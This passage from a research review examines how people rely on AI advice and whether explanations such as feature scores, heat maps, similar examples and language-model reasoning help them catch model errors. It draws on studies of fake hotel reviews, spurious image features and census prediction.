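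The rule fails badly when people and the model make the same mistakes. A reader who also believes that naming the city suggests a fake review will agree with the hotel model about campsites and see no reason to doubt it. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on those that could correct them. Agreement on familiar cases is also weak evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar ones. A hotel manager who has agreed with the model about hundreds of city hotels may trust it just as much on their first campsite review.

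In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants' reliance on the model then depended mostly on this figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer made a significant difference. Feedback can therefore correct a misleading impression, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show people which predictions to trust more than others. Lu and Yin add that people who look only at this figure may miss useful evidence from the cases where the model agrees or disagrees with them.

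A third experiment varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed and disagreed with the model. A confident disagreement reduced their reliance on the model when most of the agreement was on cases they felt sure about, but had no effect when most of it was on cases they felt unsure about. People therefore do more than count agreements, but they still judge the model only by their own opinions.

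Similarly, according to the research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people more readily accept advice that fits their existing beliefs and often discount advice far from their first judgement. But in one of the studies it cites, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

### What a lesson on machine learning would need to do

Researchers can test whether machine-learning knowledge itself improves reliance by choosing at random who receives a lesson. Suresh and colleagues point out that many of the available materials are for practitioners, computer scientists and others with a technical background. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied people without that background.

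A lesson could easily explain that models tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, but this general information applies equally to every label. In the example with ten campsites, readers who responded by using their own judgement on a random half of the reviews would lower their score from 87 to 78.5. To reach 88, they would have to overrule the model only on campsites, and the lesson would not tell them that campsites were missing from the training data.

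A good experiment would therefore test people on familiar and out-of-distribution cases, and report RAIR and RSR separately for each. If a lesson taught people to recognise unfamiliar cases, rather than just to be more cautious, RSR would rise mainly in those cases and reliance in familiar cases would stay about the same.

### Tutorials drawn from the model

Researchers can teach people what a particular model has learned, rather than how models work in general. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested two kinds of tutorial that did this, using 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake.

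One kind of tutorial was a list of guidelines from research papers. People read, for example, that genuine reviews tend to contain more concrete details about the space, such as the size of the bathroom, and that fakes tend to contain more superlatives. In the other kind, people worked through ten reviews from the training data. They guessed whether each one was genuine, then saw the right answer, the model's label and the words that had influenced the model most. Lai and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the ten reviews, including at random. A control group had no tutorial.

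In the first experiment, participants then judged new reviews without the model's help. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. Accuracy was higher than in the control group for every kind of tutorial, but the difference was significant for only two, and no kind was significantly better than another. Liu and colleagues, drawing on this experiment and an earlier one, put unaided accuracy on the task at about 51%, so the gain was probably around nine points. The model was right 86% of the time, so people had learned only a small part of what it had.

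These results measure people's skill at the task, because participants in the first experiment had no advice to accept or reject. In a second experiment, the model helped people during the task, and accuracy rose above 70%. The best result was no better than in an earlier experiment where people had similar help but no tutorial, though comparisons between separate experiments are rough. Lai and colleagues see the main benefit as independence. After a tutorial, people did about as well with coloured highlights alone as others had done with more help, so they could rely more on their own judgement. Accuracy doesn't show whether they improved by accepting more right advice or rejecting more wrong advice.

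Another experiment compared the simple model with BERT, a more complex language model that was right 91% of the time. Tutorials helped with both models, but people did better with tutorials and explanations from the simple model, even though it was less accurate. The most accurate model may therefore not be the best one to use for teaching people.

Unfamiliar cases are the larger concern. Lai and colleagues tested people on reviews from the same collection, where the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake. In the campsite example, a reader who learned to treat every named town as a sign of a fake, and used no other clue, would drop from 70% to 60% accuracy on campsites. They would also make the same mistakes as the model, and could take their constant agreement with it as proof that both were right. Lai and colleagues say that tutorials need to help people understand that a model may behave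 differently on new data. A simple start would be to include a few reviews on which the model's usual clues fail, and to explain why.

### Debugging the AI first

A lesson about a model's mistakes might avoid this danger. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (*To Err Is AI!*, 2024) asked people to look for an AI system's errors before relying on it. The 234 participants, recruited through Prolific, judged ten hotel reviews, worked on eight more, then judged another ten. In both sets of ten, they answered alone before seeing the AI's advice and the words it highlighted. The advice was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set, but nobody told participants this.

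The groups differed in what they did with the eight reviews in the middle. The 57 people in the control group judged them as usual, without feedback. The other 177 acted as debuggers. They changed any highlights they thought were wrong and said whether the AI's advice was correct, then found out whether they were right and which highlights they had missed. The researchers had chosen the correct highlights themselves, using written guidelines on fake reviews. They wanted people to learn that both the advice and the explanations could be wrong.

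The table shows the results for the debuggers.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's advice | 68% | 66% |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Every measure got worse after debugging. People who were first wrong adopted the AI's right answer less often (RAIR), and people who were first right were no better at keeping their answer when the AI was wrong (RSR). The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes in RAIR and RSR for the debuggers as a whole were not. The largest drop in RAIR, from 0.43 to 0.29, was among the 58 people who saw the AI's worst cases first, and it was significant in one test but not in a follow-up test.

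He and colleagues suggest that people lost trust in the AI because they saw its weaknesses early. In the lesson's eight debugging reviews, half of the AI's advice was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. A person who took those reviews as typical would have been right to rely on the AI less. Designers who include many errors in a lesson should also tell people how rare errors normally are.

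However, the evidence that debugging caused the decline is weak. When He and colleagues compared all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant differences in reliance during the second set of reviews or in how much reliance had changed. People may instead have done worse because they were tired. The study took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, and participants found the debugging mentally demanding. The results also provide no evidence that the lesson helped.

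The participants may also have needed a different lesson. Even on the first ten reviews, they thought the AI had been right on about 5.8, when it had been right on eight. The debuggers adopted right advice in only 38% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer. The main problem was already that they relied on the AI too little, and a lesson about its mistakes was unlikely to fix that. Such a lesson might suit people like the participants in the 2020 picture experiment, who followed most of the wrong advice they saw. An organisation could find out which problem its staff have by measuring RAIR and RSR before it designs training.

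Making people more willing to overrule an AI is risky if they can't tell when to do so. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who overrode the AI's advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

He and colleagues designed the lesson partly because real systems must give advice on unfamiliar data. But the reviews in the main task came from the same collection as the AI's training data, so the experiment could not show whether debugging helps people recognise an out-of-distribution case. A stronger test would include some reviews from outside the collection, such as campsite reviews or fakes written by a chatbot, in both the lesson and the final task.

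## Do explanations help people find flaws they were not told about?

Someone deciding whether to approve a model for use needs to know whether it gets its answers for reasons that will still hold in new places, not just whether one piece of its advice is right. Explanations seem well suited to this, because they are meant to show what the model responded to.

In experiments, explanations helped people most when the flaw was easy to see or when someone had warned them about it. They helped much less with flaws that nobody had mentioned. Even data scientists missed most of the problems that researchers had planted in a dataset, but felt confident that they understood the charts they were shown.

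### How a model can score well for a bad reason

Developers usually test a model on held-out data from the same collection as the training data. If that collection contains a spurious correlation, the held-out examples contain it too, so a model that relies on it gets a high score.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a model to tell posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism. The posts included headers and authors' names, which are strong clues within the collection but useless elsewhere. The researchers trained a second version on the same posts with many of these clues removed. They tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects.

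| Right answers | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Model trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the original model, which does only slightly better than guessing on web pages. An explanation could prevent this mistake by highlighting an author's name as the reason for the label "atheism", which a reader can see is a bad reason without knowing any machine learning.

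Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw explanations of both models side by side and said which would do better in the real world. They were good at choosing the better model. In another experiment, workers marked words they thought the original model should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, it did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

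This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can find flaws nobody has described to them. But the workers knew either that one model was better than the other or that some words needed to be removed. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) also points out that neither experiment had a group without explanations. People who saw only the posts might have picked out many of the same words.

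### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known experiment in the 2016 paper tested whether people could find the flaw in a single model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the model on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The trained model classified the animal as a wolf if the photo had snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the model had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations and answered again.

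| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have made the flaw much easier to see, but it was already easy to find. Both errors suggested snow as the cause, and 12 students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation. Snow is also easy to recognise in a photo and is obviously not part of a wolf.

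The experiment also had no group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint. Because the students judged only a bad model, the fall in trust could also partly reflect general suspicion. To check this, we would need to know how much they trusted a sound model after seeing its explanations.

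People who find a flaw in a model don't always reject it. Of the 27 students, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model, so at least one did both.

### When the labels look right

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photos of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced the label. They then rated how ready the model was to be sold, from 1 to 5.

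Some of the models had flaws that produced obvious errors. One had learned from random labels, and another had lost what it had learned in its last layer. The testers firmly rejected these models, but mainly because the models' labels were wrong, and they made little use of the heat maps.

Another model relied on the background. The researchers had given each breed its own scene in the training photos, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photos had the same scenes, so the model could label the dogs correctly without recognizing the breed. Adebayo and colleagues showed this reliance in a simpler model trained on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It gave the expected label to 97% of test pictures that contained only sky or bamboo.

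The table compares the testers' average ratings of the background model with their ratings of a sound model. Each row covers a different method of making heat maps. The gradient method marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. SmoothGrad averages these maps over many slightly altered copies of the photo. Integrated Gradients adds up the maps made as a blank image gradually turns into the photo.

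| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the testers were uncertain about the background model and did not convincingly reject it. That seems slightly too negative about the first two methods, with which the background model scored at least 1.5 points lower than the sound model. With Integrated Gradients, however, it scored slightly higher. For all three methods, most testers said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

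The testers tended to judge a model by its labels. This works well for flaws that cause visible errors, but it fails for a spurious correlation when the test cases contain the same pattern, which is when an explanation would be most valuable.

### Telling people what to look for

The 2020 study had no group who saw only the labels, so it could not show how much the heat maps had helped. It also did not test whether a warning would make a difference. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included a labels-only group and tested a warning. Its 200 participants said how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, and a random half were told about possible spurious signals. About half had trained a model before, and 52 said they had no familiarity with machine learning.

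Participants saw the model's predictions in one of four forms:

- with no explanation
- with SmoothGrad heat maps
- with concept scores, which measure how strongly a feature that the user has chosen, such as floppy ears or a striped pattern, affects a label
- with the training photos that had most influenced the prediction

The table gives the median ratings, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely".

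| | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning or an explanation, people rated the flawed model as highly as the sound one. With explanations, they gave the flawed model a 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because people did not reject the model. That standard is reasonable for someone whose job is to keep bad models out of use. But the explanations seem to have raised some doubt, since people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only labels did not.

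After the warning, people who had no explanation became more doubtful about the sound model but not about the flawed one, so they ended up preferring the flawed model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated that model below the middle of the scale. This may be because a concept score directly shows how much the feature in the warning matters to the model, while a heat map leaves the viewer to decide how much a bright patch matters. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so one-point differences are weak evidence about any particular method.

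### Why it matters whether anyone suspects the flaw

Checking for a suspected flaw and discovering an unsuspected one are different tasks. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of some images, but she doesn't know this. Each kind of explanation could reveal the problem only if she made the right choice first:

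- With heat maps, she would have to look at an X-ray that has the tag, and at the map for the label that goes with it.
- With concept scores, she would have to choose "hospital tag" as a concept and collect images that contain one.
- With influential training images, she would have to start from an X-ray with the tag and notice that the training images have it too.

She might come across the tag by luck, but if it appears on 1% of X-rays, ten images chosen at random have only about a 10% chance of including it. She would need about 300 images for a 95% chance, and she would still have to notice the tag and realise that it has no medical meaning.

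Software can make a better selection of images. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a method that selects a small set of predictions that together cover the most important features across the dataset. Crowd workers identified the better newsgroup model more often with this selection than with a random one. However, the method favors features that affect many predictions, so it would reveal snow behind every wolf sooner than a rare tag.

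The engineer's task is much easier if she knows how the hospital collected the data. If she learns, for example, that one clinic supplied most of the severe cases and tagged its images, she has a specific suspicion to test. So although a description of the training data is hard to apply to a single decision, it may be more useful to someone assessing the whole model.

A heat map can mislead even a person who knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues made heat maps for images with a tag, using some models that relied on the tag and others that ignored it. They scored how visually similar each map was to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

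| Similarity to a map that marks only the tag | Models that relied on the tag | Models that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays of hands | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Photos of dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For the dog photos, the maps marked the tag about as clearly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model. An engineer could also accept a flawed model, because when models relied on a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

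To find out which models relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images that lacked it and counted how often each model switched to the label that went with the tag. Flawed models switched more than 85% of the time and sound ones less than 10%. An engineer who suspects the tag can run this simpler test without any explanation. Explanations of this kind therefore tend to work best when people already suspect the flaw, which is when they need them least, although they may still be useful when the suspected feature is hard to add or remove.

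*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation can do this. Such a measure could help developers choose a method, but even with a high-scoring method, people might not act on what they see, as happened with some testers in the 2020 study.

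### Can people predict what the model will do?

If heat maps give people a good general understanding of a model, people who see them should be able to predict its output for new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this ability, called forward simulation, with 64 people and a neural network that recognises objects in photos. Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photos, and earned an extra 50 pence for every right answer.

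To help the participants, the study showed them 12 similar photos from the training data with the network's results. In six the network had correctly found the animal, in three it had missed it, and in three it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for these 12 photos.

People with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, and people without them 55.1%. The difference was barely statistically significant and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14. Both groups did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

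The heat maps did help participants notice the features that the maps marked. But a heat map only shows where the important pixels are, so the viewer has to guess how the network used them. In one of the researchers' examples, the network reports a train in a photo that doesn't contain one, and the map marks lines that look like rails. A viewer may guess that the network mistook them for rails, but can't tell whether rails alone are enough for it to report a train or what else in the picture mattered. A property of the whole image, such as its overall colour, may not appear as a marked spot.

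The study tested one heat-map method on one network, which the researchers had deliberately kept below the best performance of the time. Predicting a model's output also differs from finding a flaw, since someone can discover that a model relies on snow without being able to predict its output for most photos. But an auditor who wants to know where a model will fail needs some ability to predict its output, and these heat maps improved that ability very little.

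### Problems planted in a dataset

Professionals might do better with tools made for them. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into an exercise in which a model uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

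Eleven other data scientists at the company worked through the exercise while the researchers watched. Six used a generalised additive model, which is simple enough that the effect of each feature can be charted separately. The other five used SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Everyone received a tutorial on their tool.

| Problem | Noticed by |
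|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38, for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in two different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not describe people today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

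People noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. The questions also directed people to the right features, for instance by asking how age related to income.

The researchers almost gave away the last two problems in their questions. They asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now, and nearly everyone saw the difficulty. People had to notice the first four problems for themselves in the data or the charts, and they did so only 11 times out of a possible 44.

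The false ages produced a clear spike at 38 in the chart of age and income. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were significantly less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of all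 participants considered it ready.

More experienced data scientists were less willing to approve a model whose charts made no sense. This fits the earlier finding that people who did well on a machine-learning test resisted wrong advice better than most others. But expertise gives limited protection, since most of these participants worked with models and still approved one they had reason to doubt.

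Neither part of the study had a group without the tools, so the study can't show that the tools made people miss problems. Participants might have missed even more with only the raw data. The choice of tool did matter, because survey participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

### Experts who start with a question

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) suggests how experience might help. In the study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers. The novices tended to follow the charts from one finding to the next, while the experts began with hypotheses about the data and used SHAP selectively to test them.

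The experts' approach suits explanations, which work best for checking a specific suspicion. It could also lead the experts to miss problems outside their hypotheses, and Naqvi and colleagues warn that the experts' caution made them rigid. On ten multiple-choice questions afterwards, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, perhaps because the novices had looked at more of the charts. With 23 people, this gap could easily be due to chance. The scores are also weak evidence of who would find a hidden flaw, because the questions tested how well people could interpret the model's output.

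The researchers had trouble finding real experts. In the first recruitment round, 400 people scored highly on a validated test of AI knowledge, but in interviews most of them clearly knew less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. Anyone who now uses an online test to select auditors faces the same problem.

In their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call explanation tools useful for tasks such as debugging. But they criticise the wider ambition to explain opaque models to users, and want more effort put into verifying a model's output in practice. The newsgroup model supports the case for verification. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 57% on web pages, which would have alerted a developer who did not know that authors' names were the problem. An explanation could then have helped to find the cause. But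 this kind of check requires labelled data from a second source that does not share the flaw. If every hospital put the same tag on its severe cases, a model that relied on the tag would pass the test at all of them.

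## Do examples, feature scores and written reasons affect reliance differently?

A user deciding whether to accept a piece of advice from a model has only what is on the screen, whereas an auditor can test the model on data from a new source. The format of the explanation matters to the user because some formats can contain a sign that the advice is wrong, while others nearly always make it look right.

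In a small 2023 study, similar examples helped people catch errors because the examples included the model's own mistakes. In a larger 2024 experiment, people who saw similar photos without labels abandoned more of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Written reasons from language models have mostly made people accept more advice. Arguments for and against an answer may work better, but there is still little evidence for this.

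### One wrong label in several formats

Suppose the hotel-review model labels this genuine review as fake: "My husband and I loved Chicago. The room was perfect, but the lift was out of order." The table gives invented explanations for that label and what might make a reader doubt it.

| Format | What the screen shows | Possible sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | "Chicago" and "husband" count towards fake, "lift" counts against | The words prove little, or the scores almost cancel out |
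| Similar examples with true labels | Two similar reviews that the model called fake and that were genuine | The model failed on similar reviews |
| Similar examples without labels | The same two reviews and nothing else | Only a difference between them and this review |
| Written reason | "The review is full of praise and gives no details" | The broken lift is a detail |
| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs of steps that lead to the label | A step that does not follow, or a doubt that the model drops |
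| Arguments for and against | The written reason, and the point that people who invent a stay rarely invent a broken lift | The argument against |
| Source evidence | A notice from the hotel about lift repairs that week | A fact that supports the review |

Readers need to know something about hotel reviews to find the error from the feature scores or the written reason. The true labels and the hotel's notice, however, contain information from outside the model. Even someone who knows nothing about hotels can see from the labels that the model got two similar reviews wrong.

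No explanation format is certain to alert users to a wrong label. If the model had labeled both similar reviews correctly, the same screen would have made its wrong label look more trustworthy.

### How people decide to overrule a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a model's advice. Half of them used a census profile to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. Most participants worked in technology or research, and 73% said they had often used machine learning or were experts in it.

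Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again in a different order with the model's advice. For eight cases they saw LIME feature scores, as a bar chart or as coloured words. For the other eight they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The models were right on 81% and 75% of held-out cases, but the researchers chose the 16 cases so that the advice was right on only ten.

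Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for any belief that people bring to a decision. They found that participants used three kinds of intuition to overrule the model:

- Beliefs about the answer. One participant thought that truck drivers earn good money, so he or she ignored a prediction of low income.
- Beliefs about the features. Some participants thought the model gave age or occupation the wrong weight.
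- Beliefs about the model's limits. Participants doubted a prediction if the model had been wrong on both similar cases, or if it seemed to depend on gender.

Feature scores could interfere with people's beliefs about the answer. The colours marked words in the biography itself, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading the text. People without a strong view looked for a fault in the explanation and usually followed the model if they found none. In four of the ten cases where people abandoned a correct answer about a biography, they disagreed with the highlighted words but followed the model's advice anyway.

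With examples, people could read the case before looking at the explanation. They could also learn from the examples. One participant changed a wrong answer after noticing that the biography in the case and a similar example mentioned the same organisation, which turned out to be related to teaching.

### Why it helps to see the model fail

With examples, participants were right 71% of the time on both the income and biography tasks, compared with about 60% when they worked alone and 62.5% for the model. With feature scores, they were right 61% of the time on income and 64% on biographies. The gain from examples over working alone was statistically significant for biographies and narrowly missed significance for income.

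We can see where the gain came from by adding up the answers that Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks.

| | Feature scores | Examples with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the advice was right | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |
| RAIR | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| RSR | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The whole difference came from cases where the model's advice was wrong. RAIR was lower with examples, but this caused no net loss, because people with examples never abandoned a right answer that matched the model's. People with feature scores did so six times, mostly because they objected to a detail of the scores, such as a feature's exact weight.

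Most of the benefit came from cases where the model had failed on both examples.

| What the two examples showed | Right answers when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong on both | 20 of 23 |
| The model was wrong on one | 5 of 22 |
| The model was right on both | 9 of 33 |

When the advice was wrong and there was no double failure, people with examples answered correctly about a quarter of the time, not much better than the one-fifth rate for people with feature scores. In this sample, double failures appeared only with wrong advice, so seeing one was a reliable sign of an error. On the income task, which had only two possible answers, the true labels in a double failure usually showed people the other answer too.

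The feature scores also gave a sign that the advice might be wrong, but people missed it. When the scores for and against a prediction nearly cancel out, the model is probably close to the boundary between two answers. This happened with 41 of the 78 pieces of wrong advice and only 23 of the 130 pieces of right advice. People were right in only 9 of those 41 cases, about the same rate as when the scores were lopsided. Participants have to add up a row of bars or shades of colour to notice the balance, but they can read an example labelled "predicted above $50,000, actually below" without doing any arithmetic.

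These results come from 26 people, and Chen and colleagues treat the numbers as exploratory. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the study can't show that feature scores made people follow wrong advice more than the prediction alone would have. Thinking aloud may also have made participants study the examples more carefully than they would at work. Double failures would be rarer with a more accurate model.

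Chen and colleagues expect examples to most help people with little domain knowledge, because anyone can recognise a failed prediction. The five people who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people selected for unusually low scores tend to improve anyway, and each of the five judged only eight cases with examples.

Participants did not reliably prefer the explanations that helped them most. Eleven preferred feature scores and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had done better with examples. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), 68% of participants likewise found an AI that explained itself by stating a rule (deductive) more helpful than one that showed examples (inductive).

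### Similar photos without labels

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanation formats on a larger scale. Their 274 participants were psychology students, other people recruited at a university and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each person named the bird species in 12 photos, with a reference picture of every species to help. They answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12.

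The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw highlighted pixels (feature scores from SHAP), a third also saw the two most similar photos from the training data, and a fourth also saw those two photos with highlights.

| | Suggestion alone | Highlights | Similar photos | Photos with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
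| RSR | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Right first answers | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Right final answers | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

For their main comparisons, Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw photos. RAIR was 16.6 percentage points higher in the combined group than in the group with highlights alone (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9). RSR was 12.8 points lower in the combined group than in the group with no explanation (95% interval 1.0 to 24.6). Both intervals are wide, so the effects could be very small or quite large. No explanation format significantly improved either measure over the suggestion alone.

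The photos therefore seem to have shifted people towards the AI's answer, as a stronger recommendation would. When the AI mistakes one bird for another, the most similar training photos often show the species it named. They also look like the bird in question, because the software picks photos by similarity, so they support the wrong answer.

The effect of format also seemed to depend on ability, though the evidence is weaker. Among people who did at least as well alone as the AI, RAIR was higher with photos than with highlights (90% interval 1.6 to 28.6 points) and RSR was lower (0.9 to 21.8 points). The differences were not significant among people who did worse than the AI. This doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently, since an effect can be significant in one group but not the other by chance.

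The weaker group's accuracy improved with every format, including the suggestion alone, because the AI was more accurate than they were. The stronger group's accuracy improved significantly only when they saw no explanation, and only at the 90% level. Casolin and colleagues suggest that stronger participants may have engaged more with the task and the explanations. If so, they were more likely to be misled by misleading photos, even though they were better able to check the AI.

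In a forward-simulation task, people also tried to work out the AI's suggestions for four new photos from the explanations alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar photos showed the species it had chosen, people shown similar photos guessed its suggestion 33.6 points more often than people shown highlights (plus or minus 21). They could do this by recognising the birds in the similar photos, without learning why the AI had confused them with the bird being identified. Similar photos were therefore the best format for predicting the AI's suggestion, but they didn't help people decide whether to believe it.

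### Why the results on examples conflict

Unlike the 2023 study, the bird experiment showed examples without the true labels or the AI's predictions. Casolin and colleagues left these out to make the comparison with highlights fair, since highlights do not contain that information. This makes their experiment a better test of presentation, but the examples no longer revealed the AI's failures, which had warned people in the earlier study. The missing labels are probably the main reason the results differed, although the two studies also used different tasks and participants.

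The choice of examples may also explain an older conflicting result. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting the type of tree covering a piece of forest. They found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature scores. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin chose only examples the model had classified correctly, always one from the class it had predicted and one from another class, so participants could never see the model fail on a similar case. The examples may also have been less similar to the case at hand, and so less useful for comparison.

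This account explains why the examples did badly, but it doesn't cover how the feature scores did, and the two later papers summarise the 2021 results on feature scores differently. Chen and colleagues cite them as evidence that feature scores increase over-reliance, while Casolin and colleagues report that feature scores helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. Both summaries may be correct for different parts of the data, because the effects varied a good deal between the two tasks, and people know more about crime than about forest cover.

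The task can matter as much as the format of the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive texts, but that the value of explanations was substantially different when people judged a text's sentiment. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but adding an explanation made no significant difference.

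### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

A language model can explain its answer fluently even when the answer is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested several kinds of text on people who had finished high school, using problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

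The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw text that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the answer was produced. For one group this text argued for the answer, and for the other it argued both for and against it.

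| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The gap shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and is zero for someone who can't.

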